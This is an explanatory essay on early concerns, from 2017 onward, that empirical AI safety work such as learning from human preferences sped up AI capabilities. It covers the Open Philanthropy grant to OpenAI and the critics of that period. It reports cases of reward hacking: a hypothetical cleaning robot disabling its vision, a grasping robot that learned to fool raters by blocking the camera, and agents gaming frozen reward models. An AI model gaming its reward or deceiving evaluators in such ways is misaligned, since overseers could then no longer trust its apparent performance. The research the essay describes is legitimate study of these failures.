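# Early worries that empirical AI safety research sped up AI capabilities

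## What the worry was, and the ideas behind it before 2017

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or by pursuing goals nobody intended. Some of it is theoretical, while empirical safety research involves training, testing or modifying existing machine learning systems. From 2017, some people who feared advanced AI argued that this empirical work was itself harmful because it made AI systems more useful and brought dangerous AI closer, leaving less time to prepare. They were concerned about training AI systems on human preferences, training larger models for the sake of safety, and doing safety work inside the leading AI companies. Much of what people now say about the 2017 dispute was first written down between 2021 and 2023, so the date of each argument matters.

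A system's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not it does what people want. An aligned system reliably pursues the goals that people intend for it. Timelines are estimates of when AI will be powerful enough to transform or endanger the world. A capability side effect is an increase in capabilities or usefulness caused by a piece of safety research. Alignment and usefulness are hard to separate in practice. For example, a language model may contain the answer to a question but respond with irrelevant text. A researcher who gets it to answer has improved its alignment and also made something that customers might pay for.

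Safety research can shorten timelines in several ways. Most directly, other people can use a technique invented for safety to build stronger systems. Safety work can also increase revenue, because a model that follows instructions sells better, and its owner can spend the money on training a larger one, even if the safety work added no new ability. It can also attract investors and competitors, for instance when a published result convinces another company to enter the field. All these effects are smaller when the work has high replaceability, meaning that others would have done it soon anyway.

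### Differential technological development

The principle behind the worry goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He thought that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with self-replicating nanobots a single breach could end humanity. People do have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom argued that they should therefore try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. For biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He counted developments that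 help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them.

Just after stating the principle, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting, which complicates using the principle against AI research. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that developing it early could help against other risks, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

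Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would still classify work on superintelligence this way. He wonders how far such classifications simply follow whatever people are worrying about, which in 2002 was more often nanotechnology than AI. He gives five more cases in which the sorting fails:

- A nuclear force that can retaliate after an attack threatens devastation, and it also deters anyone from attacking.
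- A missile shield looks defensive, yet a country that fears retaliation less may be readier to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments a hold over individuals.
- Vaccines protect, but an attacker can withhold them from the other side.
- Geoengineering is a climate remedy to some people, while Bostrom himself later warned against forms that would let individuals alter the climate drastically.

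Nielsen talked to well-informed people who disagreed about whether the same technology was "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive. He accepts that some present technologies are clear cases, such as flame-retardant building materials. He is less sure about the long-run effects of new technologies, which the principle is meant to address, and recommends that independent evaluators assess them repeatedly. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. Locks are worth having even though they do not stop a determined burglar, and public opposition plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology.

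Like the missile shield, empirical safety research can reduce one danger while increasing another. A method that makes a model follow its users' intentions is protective if the main danger is a system that disregards them, but hazardous if the main danger is that companies build stronger systems before anyone can control them. Both may be true at once, so applying the principle to a given project requires an estimate of how much the project reduces one danger and adds to the other.

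### Two research programmes in 2016

By 2016 there were two quite different ideas of what AI safety research should be. The theory camp held that researchers must understand the foundations of alignment before they can trust any practical method. Its centre was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In MIRI's technical agenda, which Nielsen quotes, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Even if a practical system seemed to meet this standard, they also wanted a theoretical understanding of why confidence in it was justified.

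MIRI's researchers therefore studied idealised reasoners. One problem they worked on was logical uncertainty, which concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. An engineer could train a neural network to guess which statements are true, and it might guess well, but in MIRI's view the method for assigning probabilities would then be hidden inside the network. MIRI hoped that designers who understood the principles of reasoning could build a system and explain why it acted as it did.

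*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) started from the machine learning of the day. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and thought that discussing superintelligent agents could easily become speculative. They illustrated five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for an office free of visible mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, although nobody has time to check each decision (scalable oversight). It should experiment with ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it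 learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem. One approach to scalable oversight used a variant of reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the variant, it sees the reward only some of the time and has to infer the rest. The experiments would start with simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. They would then move to Atari games, and later to harder tasks in which a human might supply the rewards directly. The later dispute was mainly about a closely related idea, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

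"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described benefits beyond safety and presented them as a point in the research's favour. It said that a good solution to the limited-reward problem would probably help reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety", and that a speech recogniser that knows when it is likely to be wrong would have practical value. It contrasted its programme with MIRI's work, which it described as more philosophical and so far not much concerned with applications to modern machine learning.

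Paul Christiano, one of the six, had his own research programme, in which usefulness was close to a requirement. He thought advanced AI might well come out of "messy" methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, so he looked for ways to turn any such capability into an equally powerful aligned one. An aligned system had to be competitive, meaning nearly as efficient as the unaligned systems other people could build, because safety researchers were a small minority in AI and could not expect to get ahead of everyone else with a separate technology.

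Success in Christiano's programme would thus tend to advance capabilities as a side effect, since anything that makes aligned systems efficient enough to compete also makes them more attractive to buy. MIRI's theory carried less of this risk in the short run because nobody could put it into a product. A real theory of intelligence might still help people build intelligent systems, and MIRI later kept much of its research private.

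### Safety gained against time lost

The balance below is an illustration made up for this purpose; it comes from none of the authors discussed. Take as the unit one month's worth of safety progress, defined as what the whole field achieved in a month in 2016. A project adds *s* months' worth of safety progress and brings dangerous AI forward by *c* calendar months. The field as a whole makes *r* months' worth of progress per calendar month. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in *T* months, the field reaches *rT* without the project and *r*(*T* − *c*) + *s* with it. On this measure the project gains only if

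*s* > *r* × *c*

Both *s* and *c* count only effects that would not have happened without the project. Suppose a project adds six months' worth of progress but loses the field two months. At *r* = 1, the field has a net gain of four months. At *r* = 3, the gain and loss cancel out. At *r* = 5, the two lost months count as ten, so the field has a net loss of four months.

The field's pace may change over time, and this can turn an apparent gain into a loss. Suppose that dangerous AI is 120 months away and that the field works at *r* = 1 for the first 60 months and at *r* = 5 for the last 60, for a total of 360 months' worth of work. Someone carries out the same project at the very start. At the pace of that time, the project looks like a gain of four months' worth. But the two months lost are the last two, when the field would have done ten months' worth of work. The total is therefore 350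 plus 6, or 356, which is four fewer than without the project.

That calculation assumes that the field speeds up on a fixed schedule, for example because more students enter it each year. Bostrom stated the same assumption in a note in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He wrote that the safety field was probably growing faster than the capabilities field, and that if this growth had independent causes, slower AI progress might be desirable to give the trend more time. According to *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, delay is valuable for this kind of reason when efforts to reduce the risk are already under way or will happen by default.

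The field might instead speed up because researchers have capable systems to study. In that case, a project that shortens the early period by two months also makes the productive period start earlier, without shortening it. The field loses two months at *r* = 1 and finishes with 58 + 300 + 6 = 364, four more than without the project. The earlier loss has become a gain, although *s* and *c* are unchanged. A project may also raise the pace of research, say by training new researchers. Even on the fixed calendar, a lasting 2% increase would turn the loss of four into a gain of three.

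Months of safety progress are also not all interchangeable. *A note about differential technological development*, a 2022 forum post, has a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can do 900 of these in parallel. The other 100 fall into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years is fatal even if it completes all 900 parallel years, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces. The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. One commenter objected that nearly every action shifts timelines a little and asked how large the effect was. People tried to answer that question mostly in 2022 and 2023.

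### The argument over open publication, 2015–2017

An earlier dispute was about whether to publish AI research in general openly. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. They told the journalist Steven Levy that they preferred many AIs to a few, and Altman promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. He expected that if a villain misused it, other people's many AIs would contain the damage.

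The blogger Scott Alexander objected the same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if neither has a head start. The hope had been that the best researchers would side with Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs before the safety work is complete, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world decides when it is first used.

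Alexander said his argument depended on a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time, and on such a system being difficult to control. He conceded that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness helps by keeping a sole owner from gathering too much power. He suspected that OpenAI's founders understood the danger and had acted out of desperation in an intensifying race, and he hoped they had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

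Bostrom took a more divided view in 2017. He thought openness would probably speed up AI and leave less time to prepare, and that safety work would gain less from it because safety researchers tend to publish anyway. But he considered this a relatively weak argument, since a marginal increase in openness would have at most a modest effect on speed. He gave more weight to how openness could make the race closer. When everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. The leader may then have to give up the lead to spend six more months building and testing a control mechanism, or to use a safe version of a system that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

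But he also counted outsiders' help as a benefit of openness. Developers get more objective feedback on their system's abilities than on its safety, so they can fool themselves more easily about its safety, and outside scrutiny may therefore benefit safety most. He thought that early openness does less harm than late openness, because early results would have spread by the decisive stage anyway.

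If Bostrom ranked these effects correctly, weighing gains and losses only in months leaves out something important. A safety project could barely change when dangerous AI arrives and still do harm by helping more competitors catch up with the leader. His point about timing favours the experimenters, because a result published when dangerous AI is still far away does little to make the final race closer.

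Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it does not spill over too much into other forms of openness. A theorem about idealised reasoners meets that condition fairly easily, but the condition is harder to meet for a method of training systems to do what people want, such as the one OpenAI and Google's AI company DeepMind published in 2017.

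## 2017: Learning from human preferences as a safety project

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores what a system does. A game supplies one, but nobody has a formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a robot trained on a rough substitute may score well without doing the job. In June 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that relies on people watching the system and saying which of two attempts they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented the method partly as a safety measure. It said that enabling people to communicate their actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing the concerns about misalignment that Bostrom and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had raised. The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human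 feedback (RLHF).

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings before 2017, but mostly on small problems, often using hand-picked features of the task. Cost was the obstacle to anything larger, because a modern system might need thousands of hours of practice and nobody could pay people to score all of it.

### How the method works

Two neural networks learn side by side. The policy chooses the agent's actions. The reward model predicts which behaviour people prefer, and its score takes the place of the missing reward function. Three processes run at the same time:

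1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model adjusts to fit the comparisons collected so far.

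The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip, based on what the agent observed and did. Let *R*(A) be the sum of these numbers over clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

*P*(A over B) = exp *R*(A) / [exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B)]

Similarly, the difference between two players' chess ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Here too, only the difference between the two totals matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

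To fit the reward model, the program minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions match people's answers:

loss = −Σ [*μ*(A) log *P*(A over B) + *μ*(B) log *P*(B over A)]

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons. If the person chose A, *μ*(A) is 1 and *μ*(B) is 0. If the person called a tie, both are one half. The program discards pairs that the person could not compare.

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to do a backflip (the numbers here are invented). In clip A it hops forward, and in clip B it tips backwards and falls over. Early in training, the reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. But the person picks B, because tipping backwards is at least a start. The loss on this comparison is −log 0.27, or about 1.31; it would have been 0.31 if the person had picked A. Training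 therefore lowers the scores in clip A and raises those in clip B. If the totals move to 1.2 and 1.6, the probability of B rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51. The reward model scores what happens in a clip, so other clips of the robot tipping backwards will tend to score higher too. The agent trains on those scores and starts to tip backwards more often.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. In the example, this changes 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. The adjustment matters more when the model is confident. When the totals are ten points apart, an answer that contradicts the prediction would produce a loss of about 10 without the adjustment. The adjustment limits the loss to about 3, so a single careless answer affects the model less.

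The last component selects the pairs of clips that people compare. The team trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions varied most. If the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer clip A, the person's answer will show which of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, their predictions don't differ, and the program skips the pair. The team called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

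### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments used tasks that have a reward function, which the team hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure success. They compared training on the true reward, on human comparisons, and on synthetic comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The human raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per pair on average, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time.

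The first set consisted of eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a legged robot run or keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight, though learning was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than the true reward. The team suggested that the learned reward made learning easier by also giving credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

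The second set was seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. The team blanked out the score on the screen so that the agent could not read it. The results varied much more than in the first set.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
| Seaquest | Came near it with synthetic comparisons, but learned more slowly |
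| Qbert | Came near it with synthetic comparisons; with human ones the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders | Fell short, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Fell short, with a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
| Enduro | Beat it with human comparisons |

In Enduro, a driving game, an agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. Human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Short clips of Qbert can be confusing to judge, which may explain the failure there. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. Each result with human raters came from a single run, so differences between individual games are weak evidence.

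Finally, the team taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, and this time team members judged the clips. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that it produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the agent to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them, although changes of scenery confused it.

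Christiano and colleagues answered the objection that human feedback was too expensive by reporting their costs. For an Atari game, they estimated that about five hours of labelling cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and a day of computing cost about $25. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Because the two costs were already comparable, the team thought further savings on human labour would bring diminishing returns.

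The experiments also exposed two failures of the method. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that no person had judged, and the reward model scored them inaccurately. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this. The second failure occurred even while people were giving feedback. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the human raters. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image to help raters judge depth, but such cues will not help when a task is too complicated for raters to follow.

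### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano expected problems of that kind. His fullest account of his motives dates from 2023, when critics were blaming RLHF for the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, so it is partly a defence written with hindsight. He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical for "boring reasons", so they took little interest in the deeper difficulties. People may be unable to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, and a system might behave well until it can do serious harm. Christiano wanted a working version of the simple method so that others would see a reason to work on its flaws.

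He also needed the method for more ambitious schemes. In iterated amplification, a person works with AI assistants on questions too hard for the person alone, a new AI learns from the results, and the process repeats with the stronger assistant. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Both schemes depend on learning from human judgements, so neither was practical until that learning took less human effort.

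The 2017 paper supports the first part of this account. It treats cost as the main obstacle, describing direct human scoring as prohibitively expensive, and claims to offer the first evidence that preference learning could be economical with modern systems. DeepMind researchers were describing a related scheme by 2018, which is contemporary evidence of the plan to go further.

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using only synthetic feedback, which would have shown that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. Dario Amodei, his manager at the time and a co-author on the paper, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. This was good advice if the purpose was to change sceptics' minds, but it had a drawback for anyone worried about acceleration, because a demonstration that persuades safety researchers can also persuade companies.

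Language was part of the plan almost from the beginning. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, helped Christiano build a prototype that applied the method to a language model. The prototype used LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, and did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to build towards debate, joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started a larger team in 2018. That team completed its first language project in 2019.

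### Why the method served both purposes

The introduction to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues discussed both usefulness and safety. It said that removing the need for a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and the next paragraph connected the same problem with misalignment.

In 2017, the work added to capabilities mainly by widening the range of tasks that people could train a system to do. That range includes most paid work, since an employer can usually recognise a good report or a helpful answer without being able to write a formula for one. The method added little on Atari and the standard robotics tasks, where the team aimed to do nearly as well as training on the true reward, because anyone who had the true reward could use it directly.

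The effect is harder to judge because someone else might have done the same work later. Other researchers had been learning rewards from human preferences for years, and the team followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers, which suggests that somebody would eventually have combined it with modern networks. But most of the people Christiano had talked to thought the approach impractical, which suggests that they were not about to try it themselves. The more his demonstration changed their minds, the stronger the case that it mattered, both for safety and for the speed of AI progress. It is therefore difficult to give the work much credit for improving safety and still deny that it helped speed up capabilities.

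### DeepMind's 2018 agenda

In November 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers made the method the centre of a long-term programme. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend. They proposed learning a reward model from the user's feedback and then training an agent on it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They assumed that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

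If the second assumption holds, the method offers more than safety, because users can train agents for tasks that they could not do themselves. For tasks that users cannot judge unaided, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate the next agent. Their example was an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so the user would judge the novel with help from other agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each assistant has an easier task than the novel-writing agent, and people can train it by the same method. The researchers did not know whether the assistants' mistakes would build up from one stage to the next.

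One of the agenda's explicit requirements was that a solution be "economical", meaning that aligned agents should cost no more and perform no worse than agents trained in other ways. Otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned ones. People now often call such a loss of money or performance an alignment tax, and the aim was to bring it to zero. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating human behaviour was unlikely to stay competitive by this standard, because even a perfect imitator is only as good as the person it copies. Their own design could benefit directly from capabilities research, since a user could plug in a stronger learning algorithm as soon as one appeared.

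They closed by saying that alignment research might be "key to getting ahead of future bottlenecks to the deployment of ML systems" in complicated real settings. They presented this as a benefit and did not discuss whether removing a bottleneck might lead to dangerous systems sooner.

These two arguments for usefulness have different implications for the speed of AI progress. On the incentives argument, developers would build and use unaligned agents if those were cheaper, so a good alignment method mainly changes which kind of agent they build. On the bottleneck argument, misaligned agents are not good enough to use in many real settings, so solving alignment opens markets that would otherwise have stayed closed, and some of the revenue can pay for stronger systems. Both can be true in different markets. Companies might accept an unreliable agent for recommending music but not for managing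 their accounts, and alignment research would speed up capabilities more in markets where misalignment keeps agents from being used.

In their agenda, Leike and colleagues reproduced an earlier Atari result in which researchers froze a trained reward model and let a new agent learn from it. The predicted score kept rising while the real score collapsed. They called this kind of gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling and did not know whether better reward models could overcome it in practice. They were also doubtful about relying on MIRI's programme instead, because even complete formal solutions to its problems would still have to be adapted to practical systems.

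### What critics wrote at the time

Written complaints from 2017 to 2019 that preference learning would speed up AI are hard to find. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, was the best-documented critic of Christiano's approach in those years. He discussed it at length in online forums, but speeding up AI was not his main worry.

In comments written by mid-September 2017, Dai responded to a claim, offered with about 75% confidence, that research like Christiano's looked more promising than MIRI's. He suspected Christiano's research looked better only because fewer people had examined it. He still considered it one of the most promising approaches and wished more people would pay attention to it. His main technical question was about competitiveness. If the human overseer forbade an AI to use certain dangerous techniques, Christiano's approach would have to keep that AI competitive with one whose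 overseer did not care about safety, or with one that had no overseer. He thought MIRI's theory might instead help move mainstream research away from designs that nobody understands.

In 2017, Dai feared that human oversight would leave aligned systems too weak to compete. Later critics of RLHF had the opposite complaint, that it had made AI too useful. Dai did raise the danger of helping others build harmful AI in a later, undated comment, but he was writing about MIRI. He wrote that it was easy to imagine that the institute "publishes ideas that eventually help others to build" unfriendly AI.

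He also questioned DeepMind's agenda when it appeared. He was glad that more resources would go to what looked like Christiano's programme, but disappointed that DeepMind did not seem to have a different approach. He objected that human users are not reliably safe judges, especially once a powerful AI has begun to change the world around them. Jan Leike, the agenda's lead author, agreed that this was an important problem but said it was outside the agenda's scope. Neither of them discussed whether the work might speed up AI capabilities.

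Larks, a forum writer who reviewed AI risk research each year for donors, asked in 2017 whether researchers without safety concerns would have written each paper anyway. MIRI did well on this test, and Larks thought that its announced move towards machine learning in 2016 had been a mistake. The test came closer to the issue of whether safety research does harm, but it measured only whether a donation would add anything.

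The record is thin, and some people may have held the worry without writing it down. Dai remarked in 2017 that several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's approach without writing down their criticisms. Acceleration may have been one of those criticisms, but nothing in his comments indicates that it was. In 2022 a forum commenter mentioned an existing criticism that human feedback taught only brittle preferences and so moved the world towards more dangerous capabilities. Early the next year Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum LessWrong, recalled saying in arguments over about two years that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks". By his account, he was making the charge explicitly by about 2021, four years after the paper.

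## 2017–2018: The objection to doing safety work inside OpenAI and DeepMind

Few people criticized preference learning in writing in 2017, but people were already arguing about OpenAI, where Christiano worked on it. In April, two months before the preference-learning paper came out, the blogger Ben Hoffman wrote that OpenAI was making humanity less safe. He admired some of its safety researchers but could not see how their work fitted with the rest of what OpenAI did. He was responding to a $30 million grant to OpenAI from a funder that shared his fear of advanced AI.

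### The Open Philanthropy grant

The funder was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco organisation that mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. OpenAI had approached it about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance with one other board member.

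Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) based the case for the grant more on the partnership with OpenAI than on the money. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. But it expected the few laboratories explicitly trying to build transformative AI to be essential to safety, and it wanted to be close to one. Such laboratories could give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable and influence policy if powerful AI seemed near. Open Philanthropy thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description, and DeepMind could not take a donation because Google owned it.

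Open Philanthropy expected the sum to surprise readers. It argued that its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, so it preferred being in a position to react to events over betting on one line of research.

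It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The mathematician Sarah Constantin commented that this looked like nepotism from the outside. She also objected that a funder that chooses the organisation it can influence most, rather than the best one, can hardly account for its results in public, because the influence happens in private.

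### Hoffman's argument

Nobody knew whether the kind of research OpenAI and DeepMind were doing would lead to superintelligence, so Hoffman considered both possibilities in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*.

Hoffman argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead of other laboratories to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but that OpenAI had since made itself a close competitor. Each team would now have a reason to skip safety steps, because each would trust itself more than the other, and each might hurry if it noticed the other hurrying. Hoffman added, as Alexander had in 2015, that open publication would help less careful competitors. Like Alexander's, his argument is strongest if there is a hard takeoff.

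Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not lead to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, and it was taking money, talent and attention from people working on the long-run problem, such as those at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to those two and two other safety groups combined, and it would use up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

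Hoffman called Christiano one of the most careful and insightful thinkers on AI safety, and he thought that OpenAI's capabilities research would be very good for the world if it was nowhere near superintelligence. Neither view weakens his case, because the harm he described came from safety researchers making a capabilities laboratory look like a safety project, which they could do without inventing anything useful.

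Hoffman (2017) developed this point two weeks later in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion, and some people called the board seat a bargain because it had cost Open Philanthropy $30 million, only 3% of that. Hoffman inferred from the low price that OpenAI was getting something other than money, namely an endorsement. Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that $30 million might have been a substantial sum to it because pledges are not cash. Hoffman answered that a substantial sum would be no better, since the grant would then have enlarged an organisation that increased the risk.

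Years later, people discussed how much the money had mattered on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation. A commenter who had gone back through the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky thought that without the grant OpenAI would certainly have started, and would probably have raised its next round of money somewhat earlier than 2019. Someone else modelled frontier research as a series of $1 million attempts, each with a 1% chance of a result that impresses investors. On those invented numbers, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one such result. For a laboratory that can already afford 300 attempts, it raises the chance from 95.1% to 96.4%. OpenAI's position in 2017 was nearer to the second case if its backers would have honoured their pledges, so the grant itself probably did little to speed up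 AI. The value of the endorsement is much harder to estimate.

### Would a second laboratory start a race?

Several people who replied to Hoffman in 2017 thought he had the facts about the field wrong. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook's AI research group, Microsoft and Baidu had been doing advanced research before OpenAI existed. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was coming but thought OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go matters much more in Korean, Japanese and Chinese culture than chess does in the West, and another commenter said that AlphaGo had been cited directly in connection with a Korean investment in AI.

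Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind, but he did not think this helped OpenAI. If OpenAI was one laboratory among many, he wrote, its main effect was to absorb publicity it had not earned, which would slow down safety work more than AI research in general. The criticism of his first scenario had therefore moved him further towards the second.

Christiano, writing for himself, accepted a weaker version of the argument about races. He agreed that, other things being equal, *N* + 1 groups are harder to coordinate than *N*, but he thought it nearly as plausible that one more group would improve coordination if its intentions were good enough. He asked what Hoffman would do in Elon Musk's position if he believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively. Few people would leave AI development to those two companies. On this view, the real disagreement was about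 whether OpenAI would be more committed to safety than its rivals, and in 2017 there was little evidence either way.

In June, a commenter answered Hoffman with a link to the preference-learning work, which OpenAI and DeepMind had done together. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that the two could in theory be competitors for building human-level AI, and that it was good to see their safety teams publishing jointly. The collaboration shows that rivalry had not stopped safety researchers from working together, but the companies sacrificed little by collaborating, because the project gave neither of them a product to protect.

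Hoffman's claim about openness was weaker than his claim about competition. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but its founders had already qualified this privately. In an early 2016 email that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came nearer. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing the science was useful in the meantime for recruitment.

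In the LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, one commenter from outside OpenAI had also heard from its staff that the organization was less open than its name suggested. The commenter thought OpenAI had probably still made the world slightly worse by releasing Gym and Universe, two free software packages for training and testing AI agents, because they sped up progress a little. Christiano expected openness to have a small effect. He argued that access to the results of 2017 would not decide who could compete at the frontier later, because computing hardware and researchers would matter more.

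Hoffman was not reassured by what insiders said privately about the real plan. He thought that if experts consider an organisation's public promise harmful, they should criticise the promise as stated.

### Would it draw resources away from the long-run problem?

Hoffman's suspicion that long-run safety groups would find it harder to raise money was wrong, at least in the short run, about Open Philanthropy, the funder he was criticising. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records that the funder recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI in October 2017. Dewey described large grants to academic groups in Berkeley and Montreal and plans for a fellowship for doctoral students, and said that few other funders had entered the field. MIRI's $1.25 million a year was only an eighth of what OpenAI received, but Hoffman's argument requires that the OpenAI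 grant displaced other grants, and the size of the gap is no evidence of that.

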